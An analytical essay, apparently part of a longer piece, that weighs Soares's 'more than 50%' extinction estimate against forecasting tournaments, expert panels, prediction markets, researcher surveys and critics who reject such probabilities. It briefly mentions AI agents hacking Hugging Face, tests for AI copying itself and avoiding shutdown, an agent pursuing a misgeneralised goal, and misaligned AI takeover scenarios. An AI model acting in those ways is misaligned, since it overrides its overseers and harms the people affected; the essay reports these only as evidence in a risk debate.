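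The institute could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so it used a method called reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and closer predictions earned better scores. This rewards people for knowing what well-informed people think, which helps accuracy only if those well-informed people tend to be right.

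The institute counted it as extinction if AI killed everyone or left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Extinction caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters' figure for 2030 is one in a million. Soares's ten-year period ends in 2036, so the 2050 medians are upper limits for it. His "more than 50%" is therefore at least 45 times the AI experts' median for that period and over 1,600 times the superforecasters'. Differences in wording can't explain a gap that large, especially as the tournament's definition of extinction was slightly broader than his. But the forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

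Answers also varied widely around the medians. Shendruk (2026) reports in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that answers for 2100 ranged from 0% to about 75% in nearly every group. Seven people answered zero. Among the AI experts and superforecasters who gave nonzero answers, the middle 90% of answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

The participants who did best at reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates. The median for 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, who were only five people. These results favor the lower estimates only if reciprocal scoring measures foresight, and Hadshar notes that superforecasters did better only because they were good at predicting one another. They are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

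Doubts about how soon advanced AI would arrive explain only part of the superforecasters' low estimate. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%.

Many of the teams' reasons concerned the last step of Soares's argument, that everyone dies. Teams arguing for low numbers said that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to go to the great effort of killing them. Teams arguing for high numbers replied that an AI might make the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect, for example by cooling it, and that it would need to succeed only once.

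Although the superforecasters put the risk below 1%, they gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks, and again when it asked how they would assign 100 new researchers. They apparently thought that even a risk this low deserved more money than it was getting.

### Why eight weeks of argument changed little

In April and May 2023 the institute tried to find out why the two sides disagreed so much. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts, found through the effective altruism movement and Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the sceptics' median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's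 median fell from 25% to 20%, although many participants did not credit the discussions for their change of mind.

The two groups still disagreed after putting substantial effort into the project. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the typical worried expert spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups also expected AI to become very capable. They thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important fields.

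The two groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their answers were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and included any severe harm to humanity, such as a major fall in population or very low well-being. The worried group put the risk at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. Many of the sceptics therefore saw a substantial risk of serious harm from AI, but long after the ten years covered by Soares's estimate.

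The two groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried experts reasoned that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones extinct, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. They were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

Participants looked for questions that would have answers by 2030 and might narrow the gap between the groups. One of the best was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or a similar organization would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap.

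The sceptics said that demonstrations would change their minds more than theory would. The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face is closer to such a demonstration than anything that existed in 2023. Another finding was that each group would learn a lot from seeing whether its own peers changed their minds, so neither side's judgements are fully independent.

### The institute's panel in 2026

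The best current evidence from forecasters comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute surveys every month. Its experts are AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, and the institute also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 it asked about an AI catastrophe, defined as AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people but could leave more than seven billion alive, so the answers are upper limits on the same people's estimates of extinction risk over that period.

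The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives separate medians for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which introduces a set of forecasts made by AI models, reports the experts' overall medians.

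| AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people | Asked in | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts | 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts | 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is slow | 2026 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is rapid | 2026 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four leading AI models | 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

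The LEAP experts gave lower estimates for 2050 and 2100 than the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, although AI had advanced faster in between than most of them expected. The difference probably comes more from who took part than from any fall in concern. Tournament participants had to spend months thinking about existential risk, which appeals most to people who already take it seriously. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. LEAP requires less of its members and includes many people with no particular interest in extinction.

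LEAP's answers on AGI help explain why its medians are so far from Soares's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI, roughly, as affordable AI that beats nine out of ten professionals at almost all non-physical work. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the experts gave a 25% chance that it will happen by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Someone who accepts these estimates can't give more than a 20% chance of extinction by superintelligence before 2036, even if they agree with everything else Soares says.

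The Forecasting Research Institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, originally reported forecasts of how panellists would answer as if they were probabilities of the events themselves. The institute corrected this after readers pointed it out. The AGI question has a milder version of the same problem, because a superintelligence could exist before most of the panel agreed that AGI did.

The institute's AI forecasts come from the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that takes the median of forecasts from four leading models. On 10 September 2026, the models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). The median shifts as the models and the news change, and Harford later reported a figure below 5% for 2050.

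The main reason to take these models seriously is their record on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several of them now score about as well as superforecasters on its standard test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares the models with human scores from a single round in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is correct. The models have also presumably read human forecasts of AI risk, so their agreement with the panel is weaker evidence than agreement from a new group of forecasters would be.

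The institute's announcement also misstates Amodei's estimate. It says he put the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25%, but his figure had no deadline and did not refer to extinction.

### The forecasters' record on AI progress

By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and AI experts 8.6%. Across that question and three standard tests of AI, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

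The superforecasters and the experts both overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so the superforecasters were not biased against technology in general. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple formula that extended existing trends.

LEAP's forecasters also guessed too low. In spring 2026 the institute asked them how long a software task the best AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported that an Anthropic model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

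Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives more examples. Todd, who sits on the panel, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

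The largest errors concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. In late 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave 2054 as their median date for AI to solve an open problem of that kind. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reported that its panel was less sceptical, giving a 60% chance that AI would help solve one by 2040. Alexander (2026) recalls in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in summer 2026 top forecasters, both human and AI, still gave it only a 5% chance of happening that year. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September.

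Alexander calls AI an anomaly, a field where methods that work well elsewhere keep producing forecasts that are too low. Forecasters have begun to adjust. LEAP members who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026 raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040, and superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much as experts.

But Todd points out that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic growth so far. They have predicted its slow effect on the world much better than its rapid gains in capability. Soares's ten-year figure depends on both, because a superintelligence must be developed and also become self-sufficient in that time.

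### Prediction markets

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, gives some of the lowest figures. In October 2025, jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017), which covers extinction from any cause, stood at 1%, from about 1,800 forecasters. will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024) stood at 2%, from 142 forecasters. The site also had a 2% forecast that AI would reduce the population below 5,000 before 2100. Such a collapse is not the same as extinction, but a population that small would be in serious danger of dying out, so the forecast is hard to reconcile with a 1% chance of extinction from all causes. Different people answer each question, so their forecasts need not agree.

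The earlier forum post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* found a similar conflict on Metaculus, which gave extinction by 2100 a 0.3% chance while another set of its questions implied a 12% chance that more than 95% of people would die.

The implied probability is much higher on Manifold, where people bet with play money. A market there on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100 stood at 14% in June 2026, with 814 traders, according to Accrue.

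An ordinary prediction market works because anyone who spots a wrong price can profit by correcting it. This doesn't work for extinction because nobody would be alive to collect on a winning Yes bet. Even a trader who is certain that the real probability is 90% earns nothing by buying a Yes contract at 14 cents and holding it. The trader can profit only by selling it at a higher price before the end, which is a bet on other people's opinions.

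*Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a post on LessWrong, concludes that this pushes traders towards betting No. Those who bet No can at least collect their winnings, but the profit is tiny. When Yes trades at 14 cents, a No contract costs 86 cents and pays $1 after about 74 years, a return of roughly 0.2% a year, which is less than a savings account pays. The LessWrong user Scrooge McDuck makes the same point about No bets and thinks these markets behave like opinion polls. So a trader who thinks 14% is far too high has almost as little reason to correct the price as one who thinks it is far too low.

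Scrooge McDuck suggests looking at smaller disasters instead of extinction, because those can be counted and people can collect on their bets. LEAP's May–June 2026 survey already covered one such disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. If such events happen much sooner than forecasters expect, that would be a reason to doubt their estimates for larger ones.

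### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in California, has run the largest surveys of people who publish AI research. In 2022 it asked researchers to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of advanced AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5%. *If Anyone Builds It* cites a more alarming figure from the same survey, that 48% of the 738 respondents gave that outcome at least a 10% chance. Both figures are correct, because the median can be 5% even when almost half of the respondents answered 10% or more.

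The question has no deadline, and "e.g." means that other terrible outcomes could count too. In its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, AI Impacts tested how much the wording matters by giving different respondents different versions. Every version was about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity.

| Cause and period in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
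| Advances in AI, no period | 5% | 16.2% |
| Advances in AI, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Humans' inability to control advanced AI, no period | 10% | 19.4% |

Adding a hundred-year deadline barely changed the answers. Either the researchers expected any catastrophe to come within a century, or they paid little attention to the deadline. Specifying loss of control as the cause doubled the median, even though catastrophe through loss of control can't be more likely than catastrophe from advances in AI generally. This inconsistency shows that many of the researchers did not have a settled number in mind. Mentioning loss of control may have reminded them of a danger they would otherwise have overlooked.

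In the same survey, the framing of the question had an even larger effect on dates. The researchers surveyed gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

The means are higher than the medians because some people give very high answers. If nine people answer 5% and one answers 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%. News reports can accurately cite either figure. The median shows what a typical researcher thinks. The mean also reflects how worried the most worried researchers are, but a few careless answers can distort it.

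About 17% of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied in 2022, and about 15% in 2023. If none of those who didn't reply in 2022 would have given 10% or more, the share of all invited researchers giving that answer would have been about 8% rather than 48%. If all of them would have, it would have been about 91%. Neither extreme is plausible, but people with strong opinions about AI risk have more reason than others to fill in a long questionnaire on it. The published paper on the 2023 survey also warns, in a passage Shendruk quotes, that experts often forecast their own subject badly and that these researchers showed signs of doing so.

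*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) describes a survey by MIT and others that put three rounds of questions to 272 AI experts in late 2025. In 18 of 24 areas of risk, the experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years, according to MIT's summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. The two panels must have counted very different disasters as catastrophic, because a 10% chance in each of 18 areas would otherwise imply a total far above 0.3%.

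### A survey of AI safety leaders

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting for people who work on preventing existential catastrophe, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25%, the mean 34.1% and the range 5% to 95%. The middle half answered between 14% and 50%, and nine people answered 70% or more.

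These figures can't represent expert opinion in general, because people who think the risk is negligible rarely make a career of reducing it. The organisers chose whom to invite, and one critic complained that they favoured people who shared a certain outlook. Those who agreed to publish their answers may also differ from those who refused.

But other critics thought the selection underrepresented researchers close to MIRI and campaigners for a pause, who tend to give the highest estimates.

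The survey is still a useful test of Soares's position, because its question was much broader than his. It counted disempowerment as well as extinction, did not require AI to be the cause, and allowed more than 70 years. Anyone who agreed with Soares about the next decade would have had to answer more than 50%, and at most about a quarter did. One attendee put the chance of extinction itself below 10% and attributed most of the risk to disempowerment, which might not be a bad future.

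Late timelines can't explain much of this difference. The median attendee gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, even though the survey's definition required AI to be able to do physical jobs as well. Attendees mostly expected powerful AI within Soares's ten years and still thought humanity would more likely than not keep control of its future.

### Whether to trust the groups over Soares

The first argument for group estimates is that a median cancels out blind spots that other people don't share, while one person's estimate includes all of that person's blind spots. On the tournament's resolved questions, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical participant's, which is roughly the difference between an average student and one in the top sixth of the class.

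The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study had also spent weeks on the arguments. One commenter on the study suggested that the worried side needs long arguments because it is predicting something unprecedented, while sceptics can point to history. Another agreed that this was probably the explanation, but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one that fails to convince intelligent people with good track records is probably no exception. The second commenter added that the worried experts have more at stake, because they may be some of the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster loses almost nothing by moving from 0.1% to 2%.

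One of the two main answers from Soares's defenders is that people with very low estimates don't understand the alignment problem. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* raises this suspicion in response to a superforecaster's account of the tournament. It may be fair to some of the 2022 participants, but it is much less convincing about the safety leaders, many of whom think about alignment professionally.

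The other answer is that nearly all the forecasters underestimated AI progress. Averaging removes errors only if people make them in different directions, so the median was too low as well. The institute also found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. So far, then, short-term accuracy is no reason to prefer the low estimates or the high ones.

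That record is a good reason to raise the groups' estimates, and LEAP's rapid scenario suggests by how much. Even if AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 at only 5%. Correcting their timelines would therefore leave their estimates far below Soares's. For his estimate to be right, they would also have to be badly wrong about what very capable AI does next, and none of the questions resolved so far tests that.

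Not all good forecasters give very low estimates. In 2022, thirteen members of Samotsvety, a team with an excellent record in forecasting competitions, gave an average probability of 25% that misaligned AI would take over before 2100, assuming no other catastrophe came first. That is close to the safety leaders' estimate and well above the superforecasters', although takeover is a broader event than extinction.

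A reader who mostly trusts the groups should still allow for the possibility that Soares is right. If someone gives 90% weight to a view on which extinction within ten years has a 1% chance, and 10% weight to a view on which it has a 60% chance, their combined estimate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60% = 6.9%. Nearly all of that comes from the view they think is probably wrong. Lowering the group's figure from 1% to 0.01% would only reduce the combined estimate to about 6%. To get above 50%, the reader would have to give Soares's view more than 80% of the weight.

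*If Anyone Builds It* cites the surveys to show that concern is widespread, not to support Soares and Yudkowsky's own probability, and warns that the numbers may be nowhere near reality. It compares the way people in Silicon Valley swap p(doom) figures to trading baseball cards. It also argues that even a 5% chance of killing everyone would more than justify shutting down the field. A researcher who gave AI Impacts the median answer could accept that argument and still think Soares's estimate is ten times too high.

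## The case that no such probability can be estimated

Some critics reject putting any number on extinction risk. In their view, Soares's "more than 50%" and the superforecasters' fraction of 1% are evidence about the people who gave them but provide almost no information about AI. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the fullest version of this case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers" and want governments to stop relying on them.

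Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody has good grounds for estimating the probability of extinction from AI, but they don't object in principle to giving a probability for a one-off event. The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) is therefore wrong to attribute their view to a misunderstanding of Bayesian reasoning, the practice of updating degrees of belief on evidence.

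### No past cases and no agreed model

To estimate how likely a driver is to crash, an insurer counts the crashes among similar drivers, a group forecasters call a reference class. Extinction by AI has no obvious reference class, and the estimate depends enormously on which one a person picks. A commenter on the forum post *AI might kill everyone* notes that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests a 0.001% chance of extinction in any ten years. The commenter's own guess for humans is a hundred times lower. Soares's minimum for the same length of time is 50,000 times the mammal figure. The worried experts in Rosenberg and colleagues' study preferred to consider species that had met a more intelligent one, and many of those species died out.

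Narayanan and Kapoor don't think animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or past industrial accidents are any help in estimating the risk. None of these cases bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether people can build superintelligence and whether they would lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can estimate from them how often large ones occur. They can also use physics to estimate roughly how large an asteroid would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. AI has no comparable theory. Some researchers have estimated when AGI might arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption is much shakier than the astronomers', and it doesn't help estimate whether people could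 control AGI.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that nuclear war has no good reference class either. Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, yet governments have to judge the danger of another. Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, also gives an example of a successful forecast of a single event. In December 2021 the site asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Within days the forecast was 34%, and it rose to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while one news headline that week said flatly that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February.

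The example shows that people can forecast some unusual events usefully, but not that they can forecast human extinction from AI. There have been many invasions before, and Metaculus users could watch troops gathering at the border.

### What would count, and what would cause it

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, objects that the estimates are worded too loosely to refer to anything specific. He treats risk as the probability of a hazard multiplied by the value of what it threatens and by how vulnerable that thing is, and he finds all three vague in the debate about AI. His title quotes Samuel Marks of Anthropic, and Benthall asks what outcome could be similarly bad to human extinction. The estimates also often lack dates. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, notes that Scott Alexander, a co-author of "AI 2027",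 has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three without saying by when.

Benthall's more original complaint is that if AI helps someone design a virus that kills everyone, the direct hazard is the virus, and if AI sets off nuclear weapons, the direct hazard is the weapons. He argues that whether such a virus is possible is a question for biologists, and that people who fear one should demand better epidemiology and disarmament. He adds that if the virus is possible, somebody might invent it later without AI.

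The objection about wording is fair, but only for some estimates. Hubinger's "AI kills all humans" within ten years is about as definite as such a statement can be. The objection about viruses works best against misuse, where a person has chosen the weapon. In Soares's argument the AI chooses the method, so it can look for others if one is blocked, much as a chess amateur who guards against one of Carlsen's attacks still loses. Even if a lethal virus would have come later without AI, the timing matters to a ten-year estimate. Bringing the virus forward from 2080 to 2030 would greatly increase the risk for this decade.

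### Gut feelings

Hinton agrees with the critics about where the numbers come from. Axios reported that he told CNN anyone who gives one is "just giving you their gut feeling". His own figures fit that description. Bensinger and colleagues quote him saying that he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and he has given or accepted about the same number for 10 years and for 30. He seems to say roughly 10% to mean that the danger is serious and he is unsure, whatever the period, though he may have become more worried over time.

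A gut feeling can still be worth something. An experienced doctor's hunch about a patient deserves attention because the doctor has seen how hundreds of similar patients fared, but nobody has had that kind of feedback about extinction.

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), the software engineer Jake Gold says that most people who hear "10%" from Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, will assume it is an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events. He points out that Hubinger graduated from college only in 2019. That detail matters less than Gold thinks, since Hinton has decades of experience and finds the same figure reasonable. Social pressure may also affect the numbers. *What is "p(doom)"?* reports Isaac King's argument that professing a high figure marks the speaker as a member of a group.

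Gold wants researchers to warn people without giving numbers, and some do. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, announced that 42 mathematicians had written to the society's president because they were very worried about the speed of AI development. His announcement gave no probability, so readers can't tell whether the mathematicians think the chance of extinction is 1% or 50%.

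Hickman thinks this is what numbers are for. She cites an exercise in which 23 NATO officers had to give the probability they attached to various common phrases, because people read such phrases very differently. Numbers also expose contradictions that a phrase like "extremely unlikely" would hide, and one of her own examples happens to contain one. She imagines a person who puts extinction at one in a million, sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. But a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk implies an overall risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the person's estimate.

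LeCun also considers any guess a wild one, but he is confident that the danger is small, so he belongs with the people who give low estimates rather than those who think estimating is impossible. *ASI existential risk* quotes him calling discussion of the risk "preposterous" and saying that superintelligence "will be under our control". If he is right about control, the second of Soares's three factors, loss of control, does not hold, and the other two hardly matter. But this is a prediction about a kind of system that nobody has built, so the lack of past cases counts against it just as much. His comparison with nuclear holocaust does not set a firm limit either. If the chance of nuclear holocaust is 1% each year, it is nearly 10% over a decade, and "a lot less" than 10% could still be 2%.

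### A mathematician's second look

Gowers declines to take a position. He says that until recently he worried more about climate change, and that he had put off thinking about AI partly because he feared what he might conclude. He wondered whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years, he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to prevent it. He had once avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for a similar reason, after hearing that nobody could read it and not become a vegetarian.

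Another mathematician, Jacob Tsimerman, changed Gowers's mind about avoiding the subject. Immediately after receiving a Fields Medal in 2026, Tsimerman announced that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety. He then founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and invited Gowers onto its advisory panel. Gowers accepted because he didn't know how worried he should be, and thought the stakes were high enough that more people should try to find out.

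He pictures the debate in layers, with the arguments that first occur to everyone at the bottom, the standard answers above them, and the answers to those above that. It annoys him when climate change deniers repeat a bottom-layer argument whose answer anyone can find in seconds. He then realised that he had been doing the same about AI. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, which never came out. His main argument was that an AI could want to kill us only if it had wants, and it wasn't clear to him that it would have any.

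The usual answer is that the case for danger doesn't depend on an AI having desires like a person's. The agent that kept running to the coin's old position presumably felt nothing about it, but it went there every time. Gowers now thinks his earlier objections are the kind that make informed people roll their eyes. Before finishing his essay, he read Soares and Yudkowsky's book within 24 hours and found it better than the reviews had led him to expect. The essay is largely a reaction to the book.

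He still says he is "far too uncertain" to persuade anybody of a particular view. He would like people who dismiss the risk for bottom-layer reasons to know that those reasons have answers, and that they need to respond to those answers. His case is modest evidence that the arguments can make a capable newcomer more concerned, but the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study hardly changed their views.

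Despite his uncertainty, Gowers concludes that mathematicians' work on the problem is worth doing, because if they could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This calculation depends on how much the mathematicians would help, not on whether the total risk is 5% or 50%, and the 0.1% is an illustration with no data behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor warn about this kind of reasoning, because almost any guess becomes an enormous number when multiplied by the world's population.

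### How one estimate went from 3% to 17%

The blogger Liam Robins published his full calculation twice, and the two results show how fragile such an estimate can be. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) used a list of eleven reasons not to expect doom from Liron Shapira, the host of Doom Debates, and estimated how likely each was to be true. He merged two that overlapped and gave no number for the last, that worrying about AI doom is bad reasoning. Fourteen months later, he repeated the exercise in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026), and his estimate rose from 2.76% to 17.42%.

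| Claim | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI won't arrive by 2040 | 15% | 5% |
| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% |
| AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 1% |
| Intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% | 15% |
| Humans will detect and stop a misaligned AGI | 20% | 30% |
| AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50%, later 25% | 25% |
| People can solve alignment for superintelligence | 20% | 20% |
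| If they do, humanity will enjoy peace | 80% | 80% |
| A misaligned superintelligence will spare us | 1% | 1% |
| **Result of the steps** | 30.6%, later 37.5% | 42.2% |
| **Final estimate** | 2.76%, later 3.38% | 17.42% |

In the 2026 calculation, the chance that superintelligence arrives is 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.94. The chance that it is then dangerous and hostile is 0.99 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.505, and the chance that humans neither stop it nor receive mercy is 0.7 × 0.99 = 0.693. Multiplying these gives 33%. The other 9 points of the 42% total come from futures with no hostile AI in which peace fails for another reason, such as a dictator controlling the technology. People would survive in many of those futures, so the 42% is not an estimate of extinction.

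Robins then thought 37.5% "far too high" and divided it by about eleven, which gave him 3.38%. He had three reasons: earlier predictions of doom had all failed, superforecasters were unworried, and AI developers and government officials seemed unworried too. By 2026 he had dropped the first and third reasons. He decided that most earlier prophets of doom were cranks or zealots, and that nobody would be around to record a prediction that came true. The insiders had also started warning of the danger. He still took the superforecasters into account, giving their estimate of 0.88% a weight of 60% and his own estimate of 42.22% a weight of 40%, which makes 17.42%.

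If Robins had applied his old adjustment to the new probabilities, he would have got 3.8%, so a year of news about AI accounts for less than half a point of the 14-point rise. He acknowledges that nearly all of the rise came from changing his mind about how far to trust other people.

He also admits that the 60% is largely arbitrary. The 80% weight he had given superforecasters the year before would have produced 9%. Averaging on a logarithmic scale, which he mentions as an alternative, would have produced about 5%, because it gives more influence to very low numbers. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates argues that ordinary averages mislead when someone's uncertainty about a step spans several orders of magnitude, and arrives at a best estimate of only 1.6% for catastrophe from AI escaping control. If a person finds 0.1% and 10% equally believable, the average is about 5%, although there is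 an even chance that the "right" figure is 0.1%. But the average is still the figure that matters for decisions, because it is the overall chance of the event given both possibilities.

The decimals in 17.42% are worthless, but every version of the calculation, adjusted or not, gives a result between 2% and 43%. Robins can't say where in that range the risk lies, but his beliefs rule out both LeCun's confidence and Soares's.

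### Whether governments can use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor hold estimates to a higher standard when a government acts on them than when a gambler does. They think a state that restricts what people may build should be able to justify the restriction to those who lose by it, and that a guess can't provide that justification.

A forecaster's past record cannot show whether their estimate of extinction risk is accurate. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and a second does the same but never goes below 1%. The second will overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, yet on ordinary questions the two will look almost identical. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that telling them apart would take around a hundred million forecasts by one common scoring method and a trillion by another. The first method also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about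 something that then happens, so cautious forecasters have a reason to err on the high side.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should prefer policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible, and should reject restrictions on AI development, which they expect to make matters worse. A commenter on their essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or that they would increase it. Hickman likewise asks how much restrictions would increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof lies with those who want to limit freedom, but people who never agreed to bear the risks of AI development could say that it lies with AI developers.

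A government that lets companies carry on developing AI is also making a decision, and it is acting as if the risk were acceptable even if nobody has estimated it. If the evidence is as poor as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, it doesn't support an estimate of 0.01% any more than one of 50%.

Another commenter argued that AI risk has no clear baseline, a practical problem that better evidence wouldn't solve. An asteroid's path does not depend on us, so scientists can estimate the risk if nobody acts and then ask how much a defence would reduce it. AI exists only because people build it, and companies work on controlling their systems in order to sell them, so there is no clear case in which nobody acts. A minister deciding on a treaty needs to compare the risk with and without it, and can't do that with Soares's single figure for the next decade. Soares and Yudkowsky have made a similar objection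 to single figures.

### Whether "more than 50%" survives better

Soares at least avoided false precision. If his real figure is 80%, it could be almost 30 points too high and his statement would still be true, whereas Robins's 17.42% is almost certainly wrong by some amount. The argument about undetectable exaggeration concerns tiny probabilities, so it doesn't apply to his estimate either. If a forecaster keeps giving 60% to things that happen one time in twenty, a few dozen questions are enough to show the error, but Soares has made too few dated predictions for anyone to run that check.

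But giving a threshold instead of a number protects only against small errors, and the critics allege huge ones. If the choice of reference class can change the answer by a factor of thousands, it can easily move the answer across 50%. Much smaller disagreements can too. Someone nearly as sure as Soares about what follows superintelligence would still end up below 50% if they gave it only an even chance of arriving in time. Robins showed his working, so readers can see which of his numbers matter most, whereas Soares said only that his estimate was above 50%.

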